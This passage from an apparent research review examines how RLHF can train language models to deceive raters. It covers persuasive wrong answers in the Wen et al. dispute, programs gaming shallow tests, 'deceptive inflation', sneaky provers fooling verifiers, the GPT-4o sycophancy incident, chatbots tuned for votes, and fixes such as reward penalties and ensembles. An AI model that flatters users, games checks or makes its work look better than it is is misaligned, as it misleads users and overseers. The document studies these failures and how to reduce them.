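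Wen and colleagues also defended the setup as realistic. Common training software shortens long texts, and many companies cannot afford to train on full documents, though the largest AI companies probably can. They withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have too little time to check a long article. This also followed earlier experiments in which the judge did not have the full text.

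The comparison with hurried raters has some merit. The raters had three minutes, and a typical adult would need about 15 to read one of these passages. But the raters could still look for the relevant part, which the reward models could not do. The judges in the earlier experiments also had help, such as a tool that marked genuine quotations and, in some conditions, a debate between two models.

The model-organism description is harder to reconcile with the paper, which contrasts its own "standard, innocuous practices" with experiments that deliberately provoke misleading behaviour. To support that contrast, the paper also reports a test of a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe almost perfectly detected misbehaviour in a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger, but did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained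 model. This suggests that the two models misbehave in different ways, but it doesn't show that the RLHF-trained model's training was typical.

The two sides still disagree about whether the misleading behaviour was unintended. Wen and colleagues maintain that it was, although they call intentionality a spectrum and accept that people may draw the line differently. They also support research on how details such as shortened passages affect deception. Chandna and colleagues think the paper's importance depends on the behaviour being unintended, and suspect that an unrealistic setup produced much of it. They agree that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that this study shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF. They think the study's faults probably inflated the effects.

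### Missing information as a third source

The finding that raters approved more wrong answers after this training still holds. *The Policy Cliff*, published before the re-examination, attributes the increase to a reward that favoured human cognitive biases. The missing passages could also explain it, even if the labels did not favour persuasion over correctness and the reward model did not extrapolate badly from them.

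Suppose that raters who have the passage approve outputs at the following invented rates, and that right and wrong answers are equally common.

| | Plain argument | Persuasive argument |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 70% | 80% |
| Wrong answer | 40% | 60% |
| Average | 55% | 70% |

These raters value correctness more than persuasion, since they approve a right answer with a plain argument more often than a wrong answer with a persuasive one. But a reward model that doesn't see the passage cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, so at best it learns the average approval rates, 55% for plain arguments and 70% for persuasive ones. Training a model against it makes the arguments more persuasive and leaves correctness unchanged, so approval of wrong answers rises from 40% to 60%. Wen and colleagues found this pattern in reading comprehension.

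The reward model's error can be split to show the effect. Let R_seen be the average score that raters would give to all cases that look the same to the reward model. Then

R_train − R_human = (R_train − R_seen) + (R_seen − R_human).

The first part is ordinary misgeneralization, which more labels can reduce. The second part comes from missing information, so it remains no matter how many labels the developer collects. A KL penalty can limit how far the policy exploits it, but only supplying the passage removes it. The raters' weakness also matters, because perfect judges would not approve a wrong answer, however well argued.

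Raters can also lack information, which adds to R_human − R*. Lang and colleagues study this case and cite the experiment by Wen and colleagues as evidence of what they call deceptive inflation, in which a policy makes its results look better than they are. They also define overjustification, in which a policy accepts a worse result to make a better impression, for example by filling a log with unnecessary detail. They prove that if what happened fully determines what raters observe, a policy that is optimal under RLHF but not in reality must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

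When raters lack information, a developer who knows what they believed can sometimes recover the true reward from their choices, but Lang and colleagues show that in other cases the choices leave it ambiguous. When only the reward model lacks information, the developer can give it the information the raters had.

Missing information may not be the only source of the persuasive wrong answers in this experiment. Chatbot Arena users may have preferred confident answers to correct ones, and a reward model trained on their comparisons may have generalized poorly to arguments about stories. To separate these three sources, researchers could vary whether the reward model receives the passage while keeping the policy's input, the labels and the model fixed, and have fresh raters judge the answers. No one appears to have published such an experiment.

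### What remains of the programming result

The programming experiment avoids the main objection because its reward came from running each program on two tests, so there was no reward model to misgeneralize and no passage to withhold. The reward was flawed because it didn't cover most of the ways a program could fail, and the raters largely ignored them too.

R_train therefore included the gap R_human − R* by design, as in the experiments with simulated users by Williams and colleagues, but here real people judged the results. The raters wrote their own tests, which the policy had never received, and its wrong programs often passed them. The policy had learned to pass shallow checks in general, not only the tests used in its training. This is fairly good evidence that rewarding programs for passing a few simple tests can produce errors that people miss.

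It is weaker evidence about RLHF as developers usually practise it, because the reward used no human preference labels. A reward model trained on people's judgments of programs might have learned to reward other qualities, such as readable code, which would have made errors easier to spot.

Token limits may also have affected the programs. The training code limited both problem descriptions and the policy's programs to 384 tokens, which cut off part of roughly 30% to 35% of the descriptions. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the policy may have written dense code to stay within the limit, or complicated code to cover conditions missing from the description. Either could make programs harder to read without any pressure to fool people.

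However, dense code would not by itself pass a rater's tests. In the forum version of their article, Chandna and colleagues say they would be "somewhat surprised" if these limits explained most of the effect in programming. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the 18.3-point rise in approval of wrong programs comes from problems that the policy failed both before and after RLHF, and problems with incomplete descriptions are probably overrepresented among them. Repeating the experiment with longer limits would show how much of the rise remains.

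### Related studies with human judges

A later study, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), measured satisfaction and four habits in models before and after RLHF: empty rhetoric, vague qualifications, unverified claims, and "paltering", or misleading people with statements that are literally true. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%, and all four habits became more frequent in a simulated marketplace. But satisfaction differs from the measure Wen and colleagues used. A high rating shows that an evaluator liked a response, not that they examined a false claim and judged it true.

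*RLHS* (2025) is better suited to detecting whether raters lacked information. Its human participants used a chatbot in a marketplace, decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction, then rated it again after learning about the outcome. If a participant's rating drops, they probably lacked that information when they first approved. If it stays high although the purchase was bad for them, they may simply like the way the chatbot talks. The study also scored how much participants actually benefited, which provided a standard independent of their approval.

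*RLHS* compared ordinary RLHF on immediate ratings with training on feedback given in hindsight. The hypothesis was that satisfaction with the RLHF models would often fall once people learned the outcome, and that hindsight training would reduce the fall. *RLHS* reports that in tests outside the training domain, the models trained with hindsight did better than the untrained and RLHF models on every measure. The method suits purchase decisions because the outcome soon becomes clear. It would be harder to apply to questions about history, where a user may never discover that the answer was wrong.

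The mathematics experiment by Kirchner and colleagues shows that a policy can learn to fool people without any human preference labels. They used known answers to train a small model, the verifier, to recognize correct solutions. They then rewarded a larger model in a "sneaky" role for writing wrong solutions that the verifier accepted, and repeated the process over several rounds. As training went on, people with limited time judged the sneaky solutions less accurately.

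The verifier's labels were accurate, so biased labels cannot explain why people were fooled. The weaknesses the sneaky model found in the verifier must have overlapped with people's, which surprised Kirchner and colleagues. Their experiment deliberately rewarded wrong answers, which ordinary RLHF does not do. Still, it supports the possibility that a policy can learn from a reward model's mistakes how to exploit human weaknesses that do not appear in the labels.

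## Evidence from deployed chatbots

Companies that run chatbots can see how ordinary users react when a new model answers their questions. The companies' reports rarely give correct answers to check the model's against, and they leave out many details of its training. But a few describe models that won users' approval through flattery, warmth or style, which helps show where such behaviour comes from.

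### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI realized something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

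OpenAI published two explanations, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on April 29 and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on May 2. In the first, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In the second, which was more detailed and more cautious, it said the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

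The checks before release gave conflicting results. The new model generally did well on offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, but none of the ones OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Expert testers, who talk with each model before release, did not report sycophancy as such, but some were concerned about the new tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released the update.

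OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems block a release even if A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early. Only one of the main commitments concerned the reward itself. OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

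### Approval in the test and complaints afterwards

The users in the A/B test were similar to a new group of raters, and they approved of the new model. They probably would not have approved if it had shown reward-model errors that people can see, like those in the over-optimized summaries. Their approval therefore suggests that the problem came from rater preferences.

However, the A/B test was not fully independent of the training reward, because both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The test also measured side-by-side preferences and usage. A policy trained to earn thumbs-up should earn more of them in a test, whether or not its answers are better.

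The same users may have approved of the update at first and complained later, because a compliment that pleases someone the first time can annoy them by the twentieth. A rating of a single answer cannot capture that change. OpenAI favours this explanation. But the complaints may also have come from users who never liked the update. If 60% of users liked it and 40% disliked it, it would win an A/B test and still annoy 200 million of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI published no figures that distinguish between these explanations. The complaints were also more about flattery and bad encouragement than factual errors, so they are only indirect evidence about wrong answers.

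OpenAI's explanation also suggests that the problem may have been how it combined its reward signals. Suppose, for illustration, that a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a plain one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on the user signal. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and the user signal 0.2, the flattering answer loses by 0.4 points. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, it wins by 0.2. The policy could therefore become sycophantic even if each signal accurately predicted the judgments it was based on, because the developer had increased the weight of the biased signal.

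### An experiment with heart reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more controlled test of user feedback at Meta. The researchers used the hearts that people can attach to messages from the Meta AI chatbot. Users do this for only about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a message would receive a heart, using a million examples, a tenth of which had one.

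They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight of this reward. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, and the reward models for both were trained on annotators' comparisons. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight of the heart reward | Change in hearts from users | Average helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
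|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and the number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Users' real preferences evidently shaped the policy. The reward model's average score rose by 18% and 33%, both within the margin of error of the measured increases in hearts, so there is no clear sign that predicted approval rose more than actual approval.

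The goodbyes suggest a reward-model error. Users often give a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model seems to have learned that saying goodbye earns a heart. When this reward had its highest weight in training, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, even in reply to gibberish. Han and colleagues do not report how users rated these needless goodbyes, but probably few wanted them. The same training run seems to have produced both a tone that users liked and a habit caused by the reward model's error.

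The experiment also suggests how such a reward could weaken accuracy. Users gave hearts to factual answers they thought were correct, among other messages, but the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones. Han and colleagues considered it useful only for tone or style. They did not measure the three versions' factual accuracy. The fall in helpfulness scores does not show that warmth makes answers worse, because giving the heart reward more weight also reduces the other two rewards' influence on training.

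### Length and tone on Chatbot Arena

Public voting offers evidence from outside the companies' own tests. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, a user writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site ranks models by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four features of style to the formula:

P(A's answer wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

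Here β is a model's strength, each z measures the difference between the two answers in one feature (length, headers, bold text or lists), and each γ is that feature's weight. LMSYS divided each difference by the two answers' total for that feature, then normalized the result. The division makes 20 extra tokens count for more between short answers than between long ones.

Length had a weight of 0.249, while the three kinds of formatting had weights between 0.019 and 0.031. If normalizing means scaling to a standard deviation of one, an answer with a length advantage of one standard deviation has a 56% chance of beating an answer from an equally strong model. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Much of the apparent appeal of lists therefore came from the length of the answers that contained them.

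Controlling for style moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. These changes don't isolate bias because, as LMSYS notes, longer answers may really be better, for example because they explain their reasoning. The formula accounts for each model's average strength, but a model's longer answers may still be more accurate than its shorter ones. The style-control analysis includes no estimate of truthfulness, unlike the analysis of Anthropic's preference labels by Sharma, Tong and colleagues.

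In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), LMArena (now Arena) extended the method to emojis and tone, which a language model classified. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and LMArena concluded that voters generally prefer emotional expression to a dry, factual style. The raw win rate exaggerates the evidence for this, because newer models also seemed more expressive, and their answers may have won for other reasons. In the regression, which accounts for model strength, the weights for tone were much smaller than that for length, and the weight for emojis was close to zero.

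### A version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for votes

In the same month, Meta showed how well a company can do by training for such votes. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reported that an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model reached second place on the site, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta released a different version to the public. In a statement that Willison (2025) quoted, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena changed its policies and published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons. According to The Decoder (2025), the model's answers in these comparisons were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

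AI News reported that several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did better than the public version of Meta's model when LMArena tested it. Voters clearly preferred the experimental version. Unless Meta had trained on some of their earlier votes, these voters were new raters, so whatever reward Meta used had not diverged from their preferences.

The experimental version's rank fell once LMArena controlled for style and sentiment, so part of its success probably came from its manner. But the votes don't record which answers were correct, so they are not evidence that this version gave more wrong answers. Meta has not published the training details. It may have trained the model on labels that favoured this style, or written the style into the model's instructions.

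### Users and paid annotators

Most of this evidence concerns users and may not apply to the paid annotators whose labels train many reward models. An annotator usually follows written guidelines and judges answers to someone else's question. A user judges an answer to their own question, and that answer may praise their work, approve their plan or refuse their request. In Meta's experiment, the reward model sometimes penalized proper refusals because users seldom react well to them. An annotator has less reason to mind when someone else's request is refused. The simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiments had a stake in the answers similar to that of real users. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that people who write the prompts give more biased labels.

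Having a stake in an answer can also make a user a better judge of it. A programmer who needs working code has a strong reason to care about mistakes and may find them within minutes. But users often rate an answer before trying it.

Users also normally rate a single answer instead of choosing between two, and the rating may reflect earlier messages in the conversation. Han and colleagues tested the effect of rating single answers by keeping one answer from each pair in Anthropic's helpfulness data and labelling it good or bad according to whether it had won. A reward model trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate at predicting preferences than one trained on the pairs. The format therefore seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, but the labels still came from raters comparing two answers. The test did not cover users who have a stake in the answer, or cases where only the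 few who feel strongly give a rating.

Chandna and colleagues rely on the distinction between users and annotators in the dispute over the experiment by Wen and colleagues. They attribute the misleading incentives seen in real products to training on users' feedback. Chatbot Arena voters fall between the two groups because they write their own prompts, like users, but compare two answers side by side, like annotators.

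### Approval that users later regret

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study linked to Anthropic, used automated classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude. The classifiers flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or lead the user to hand over value judgments or personal decisions to the chatbot. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations carried a severe risk of distorted beliefs. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms received a thumbs-up more often than average.

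In about 50 conversations, users had sent personal messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and they often regretted it later, with comments such as "it wasn't me". In about 50 others, users had adopted conspiracy theories or other false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them, and most still believed them. OpenAI's emphasis on long-term satisfaction implies asking for ratings later. This could catch the first kind of harm but would do much less about the second, because a user who still holds the false belief has no reason to lower the rating.

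Sharma, McCain and colleagues also tested a preference model (a reward model) trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On artificial prompts, it sometimes preferred the riskier answer. The learned reward was therefore flawed, but the flaw could have come from the labels or from how the model generalized from them.

Risky conversations with Claude became more common in the user-rated data after May 2025, around the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers say the data do not support blaming any particular model version, because the users who gave feedback, or their trust in AI, may also have changed. They also do not attribute the trend to a particular training signal.

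### Several changes and private data

OpenAI's explanation is the most specific of these explanations of a released model's behavior, but it is still an early assessment by the company involved. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* says such accounts are consistent with biased preferences, but that the wider evidence that RLHF amplifies sycophancy is mostly observational and cannot separate causes.

OpenAI said that each change in the GPT-4o update had looked beneficial on its own and that the combination may have caused the sycophancy. Testing every combination of the three changes it named would require eight models. Even if sycophancy appeared only when the thumbs-up signal was present, researchers would still have to find out whether users had rewarded sycophancy or training had exaggerated a weaker preference. They would need the original ratings, the scores the model received in training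 and users' judgments of its final answers. Outsiders don't have access to any of this data.

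## Trials of regularization and reward-model repair

Outsiders cannot inspect the data behind a released chatbot, but researchers can gather evidence about the source of an error by trying remedies on models they control. If they repair the reward model, keep the same labels and raters, and the persuasive wrong answers disappear, the reward model caused them. If the wrong answers remain, the raters' judgments are the more likely source, unless the policy doesn't know the correct answer. This reasoning fails for several common remedies, which either weaken every effect of the reward at once or add new information about which answers are correct.

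### The KL penalty and early stopping

If a base policy agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and a reward model scores the agreeing answer one point above a correction, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(1/β). That policy agrees 29% of the time if β is 2, 40% if β is 1, and 65% if β is 0.5.

These figures are the same whether the one-point lead comes from raters who like agreement or from a reward model that generalized badly from accurate labels. A strong penalty limits the damage in both cases, but it would hold back a correct answer with a one-point lead just as much. No value of β changes which of the two answers training favours.

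*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* includes an analysis that implies the penalty is more effective against rare, extreme scores. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and 1% score 10. With β at 10, training makes agreement slightly rarer. With β at 1, it makes agreement far more common, because it strongly favors the few answers that score 10. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters would choose an answer with a nine-point lead 99.99% of the time. Few human preferences are that strong, so a score of 10 is probably a reward-model error.

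A policy that stays close to the base policy can also still produce answers unlike those that raters judged. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the labels often compare answers from a different model. In one of their tasks, a 52-billion-parameter model wrote the labelled answers, while the policy was a small version of Google's PaLM 2.

Early stopping limits optimization more directly. Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds the value of N at which true reward peaks in best-of-N sampling. It can also tune a softer version, which picks answer i from the N samples with probability proportional to exp(λrᵢ), so the highest-scoring answer isn't always chosen. A third version sets N to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution. This version closely approximates the best policy under a KL penalty, so a developer can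 compare penalty strengths without training a new policy for each.

HedgeTune needs a set of answers with both true scores and scores from the learned reward model. If raters supply the "true" scores, HedgeTune finds the point where their approval peaks. But if a policy exploits the raters' bias, their approval may keep rising, and HedgeTune would then find no peak at which to stop.

### Extreme errors at a small divergence

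A KL penalty can fail even against reward-model error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that whether it does depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. If the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average learned reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

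For example, suppose one in a million of the base policy's answers contains an oddity that earns 1,000 points. A new policy produces such answers 0.5% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by about 5 points, but its divergence from the base policy is only about 0.04, so the penalty for the change is small. If one answer in a trillion earned a million points, the policy could gain the same 5 points by giving such answers five times in a million, at a divergence below 0.0001. In both cases, the quality of nearly all the answers is unchanged.

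With a light tail, the same trick requires a large divergence. If the chance of a score above t were exp(−t), producing 1,000-point answers 0.5% of the time would take a divergence of about 5. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true reward are light-tailed and independent of each other, and true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise true reward without limit. They concede that independence seems not to hold in practice.

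They then examined two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger one's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score highly. The best scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the Llama model was extremely unlikely to produce it. Using it 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02, with a divergence of over 13 from the Llama model. These results suggest that the reward models of the time were not vulnerable to this failure, and a developer can rule it out by capping the reward.

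The failure is mainly a concern when the reward model is in error, because ordinary rater bias would not produce a score of 1,000. If raters choose a wrong answer 62.5% of the time, it gets a lead of only half a point. That lead is still enough for a persuasive wrong answer to win, and capping extreme scores would not remove it.

### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, it is harder for a policy to exploit all of them at once. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this idea with an ensemble, a group of reward models whose scores are combined. They pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then made five reward models from each pretrained model, again changing only the seed. Two of their three tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and giving helpful answers, used human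 preference labels.

The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on held-out labels. But two models from different pretraining runs, even when trained on the same labels, chose different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time.

Disagreement among the reward models in an ensemble can serve as a warning. One combined score that Eisenstein and colleagues tried is the mean of five scores minus their standard deviation, so disagreement lowers it. The following scores are invented.

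| Answer | Scores from five reward models | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Off-topic | 3, −1, −1, −1, −1 | −1.8 |
| Wordy and evasive | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 |

The first reward model alone would pick the off-topic answer. The ensemble rejects that answer but picks the evasive one, because all five members make the same mistake.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles did better than single reward models, and that ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did best. However, policies still exploited errors that all the members shared. Summaries became too long when the reward was for summary quality and too short when it was for factual consistency, and the assistant overused formulaic answer formats. The researchers used only models, not people, to judge the results: a larger reward model trained on the same labels and,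 because that model might share the members' errors, a version of PaLM 2 not trained on those labels.

An error that survives an ensemble doesn't necessarily come from the raters. Biased labels are one source of shared errors, since every member learns from them, but members can also generalize badly in the same way. For example, the reward for factual consistency came from a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, not from raters' preferences, and the policy could probably score well on it by making fewer claims.

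Coste and colleagues had reported better results with ensembles, but their labels came from a gold reward model with random noise, so the ensemble members had no systematic bias to share. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less compute, such as several output layers on one shared model, or a single model made by averaging the parameters of several. These designs may offer less protection, because reward models built on one pretrained model tend to share its errors.

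### More labels from the same raters

Adding labels helps when the reward model gives wrong scores to answers that the raters would have judged correctly. Labels on the current policy's answers help most directly, because these are the answers the reward model is scoring wrongly.

More labels don't help when raters prefer the wrong answer, as the exhausted raters described earlier did. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* analyses the case of unlimited labels. For a user's false belief, let P be the chance that raters choose a given agreeing answer over a given correction, and let B be the average of log[P/(1 − P)] over all such pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, agreeing answers receive a higher average score than corrections exactly when B is positive.

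B depends on how strong the preferences are as well as how common they are. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the pairs, but only 1% of the time in the rest. B is then about −0.1. The reward model therefore scores corrections higher on average, even though raters usually prefer agreement.

The paper concludes that sycophancy is a feature of people's preferences "rather than a failure of the reward modeling process". But its analysis assumes a reward model with unlimited data and capacity, which largely rules out misgeneralization. The analysis therefore shows that biased raters are enough to produce a sycophantic reward, but not that they are the usual cause.

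Adding new labels can also turn reward-model misgeneralization into label bias. If the reward model has led the policy to exploit a weakness in raters' judgment that no earlier label covered, raters will approve the resulting wrong answers in the new round of labeling. The gap R_train − R_human then shrinks, and the reward model predicts raters better, but the labels now contain the bias. Using added labels as a test therefore requires counting wrong answers with an independent answer key.

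### A penalty for agreeing with mistakes

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes changing the reward instead of the labels. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The corrected reward is

r_corr(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ(x)A(x, y), with λ(x) = max{0, β log(m₁/m₀)}.

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the base policy's agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over its other answers, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. If every agreeing answer scores one point higher than the others, λ is 1 and the difference disappears. If training would already reduce agreement, λ is 0. This reward produces the policy closest to ordinary RLHF, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, among all policies that agree with the false belief no more often than the base policy does.

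The penalty is thus meant only to stop RLHF from making sycophancy more frequent. A base policy that agrees with a mistake 20% of the time may still do so after training. Training also still favours the highest-scoring answers within that 20%, so the sycophantic answers could become more persuasive.

The penalty would be needed on only some questions. The researchers generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user for each test question, then scored them with public reward models. On about 30% to 40% of questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Best-of-N sampling made sycophancy more common on these questions and less common on the others.

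Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so the paper also derives a single value for all prompts that contain false beliefs. Either version needs a reliable detector of agreement, such as a language-model judge or a small classifier. Agreement is often implicit, and a policy might learn to endorse a belief in ways the detector misses. The developer also has to know which beliefs are false, or the penalty would also apply to agreement with users who are right.

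The paper didn't train a policy with this penalty. It cites an experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman subtracted a classifier's sycophancy score from the reward. According to Lamparth and colleagues, sycophancy in comments on 300 poems then fell as the number of candidate comments grew to 32, whereas it had risen with one of the original reward models. GPT-4 judged the sycophancy, and the experiment did not measure the quality of the chosen comments.

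Like retraining on rewritten answers, this penalty would cancel any reward advantage for agreement, whether it came from biased labels or reward-model misgeneralization, so its success would provide little evidence about which was the cause.

### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

Removing one bias can make another worse, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model, against a reward model from the Skywork series and subtracted a penalty for length:

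corrected reward = r − λ × (number of tokens)/100.

The experiment consisted of twelve runs of 600 steps, with four random seeds at each of three penalty strengths (λ = 0, 4 and 8). All runs used the same KL penalty, reward model and source of prompts. The table gives averages, with 95% confidence intervals for the most affected measures.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
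| Length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended) | 56% | 56% (53–58) | 52% (47–57) | 41% (29–52) |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% (78–82) | 82% (80–83) | 84% (82–85) |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed. But at the highest penalty strength, the policy's accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 15 percentage points, and it stated more confidence in its answers. Its confidence also became a worse guide to correctness. The chance that it was more confident in a random correct answer than in a random wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Training without the length penalty had none of these effects, so RLHF alone did not cause them.

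Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a policy under pressure to be brief drops hedges because they take up words, and that reward models tend to prefer the more confident answers that result. This could explain the 4-point rise in stated confidence, but not why the policy got more questions wrong, which caused most of its overconfidence. The researchers did not test whether confidence influenced the reward more after the penalty, or whether the policy refused more questions. The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain because the interval for TriviaQA is wide.

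Sycophancy did not change significantly. The policy abandoned a correct answer after a user's objection 58% of the time without the penalty and 60% of the time with the strongest penalty.

The experiment used one policy and one reward model. A language model graded the TriviaQA answers against an answer key, so the accuracy figures measure correctness rather than approval. Nobody tested whether people found the shorter, more confident answers convincing.

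### Why a fixed test set can miss the change

Lamparth and colleagues prove that a fixed test set can miss such a failure. Their proof uses a simple case in which each answer has three numerical features, which we can call length, confidence and correctness. The learned reward is the sum of all three, the true reward is correctness alone, and the repair removes length from the sum. The three features are unrelated in the test answers, so the repair appears to remove only length.

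Removing the reward for length affects a policy differently depending on how the features correlate in the base policy's answers. If each feature has a standard deviation of one, the removal changes the average of any other feature by −ρ/β, where ρ is that feature's correlation with length.

The same repair can affect two base policies differently, as this invented example with β = 1 shows. In the first policy, length has a correlation of −0.5 with correctness and none with confidence, so the repair raises correctness by 0.5 and leaves confidence unchanged. In the second, length has a correlation of 0.3 with correctness and −0.5 with confidence, because short answers tend to sound more confident. Here the repair lowers correctness by 0.3 and raises confidence by 0.5. Both cases use the same reward models and test answers, so every test score is the same.

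The proof shows that test scores can mislead, but it doesn't show that they usually do. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which the rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and outcomes was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning.

### Thirty published repairs and their judges

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on removing biases from reward models or from related training methods. None reported enough to show that a bias had disappeared rather than moved elsewhere. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. Twelve reported better policies but did not measure enough of the other features that might have changed. The remaining thirteen either did not measure true reward or did not isolate the repair's effect on it. No paper measured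 the confidence of the resulting answers.

A repair can weaken the correlation between score and length across all answers without weakening it among answers to the same prompt. One published method estimates how scores rise with length across all answers and subtracts the trend. In a test on one set of prompts, this reduced the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N selection compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those the average correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. On mathematics questions, one of the five reward models chose correct answers 67.9% of the time after the correction, down from 71.5%.

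The survey also covers some of the largest gains reported in 2025 and 2026. The table compares four methods from the survey, RRM, CDA, CROME and FiMi-RM, with this length correction and with HedgeTune. The win rates are adjusted for length and come from AlpacaEval, a benchmark where a language model compares a policy's answers with a reference model's.

| Remedy | Reported result | Judged by |
|---|---|---|
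| RRM: extra training pairs that discourage preferences unrelated to the prompt | Win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5% | Language model |
| CDA: training pairs altered to counteract biases | Win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2% | Language model |
| CROME: pairs altered in relevant or irrelevant ways | Win rate of 59.9%, against 52.4% without the repair | Language model |
| FiMi-RM: a fitted length effect removed from the reward | Higher win rate in all seven settings | Language model |
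| Length correction, retested | Average accuracy in mathematics fell from 62.1% to 61.2% | Answer key |
| HedgeTune: stopping at the peak | Found the value of N where true reward peaked | Gold reward |

The gains in win rate are large, but they are based on a language model's ratings, so they don't show that there are fewer wrong answers or that people would find fewer of them convincing.

The survey's clearest human evidence dates from 2023, when Shen and others trained a reward model together with a small second model that captured the effect of length, then discarded the second model before training the policy. Human judges preferred the resulting answers to those of an ordinary RLHF policy about 57% of the time, counting ties as half, and the answers were shorter. Both reward models had learned from the same human labels, so the improvement suggests that the ordinary one had exaggerated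 people's liking for length. Because the judges reported only their preferences, the result doesn't establish how many of the answers were correct.

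## Trials of better rating and assisted judging

A reward model that perfectly predicts its raters' judgments would still reproduce their mistakes. To bring R_human closer to R*, a developer can change the raters' working conditions, the questions they are asked or the help they get, or can hand the judging to a language model that follows written rules.

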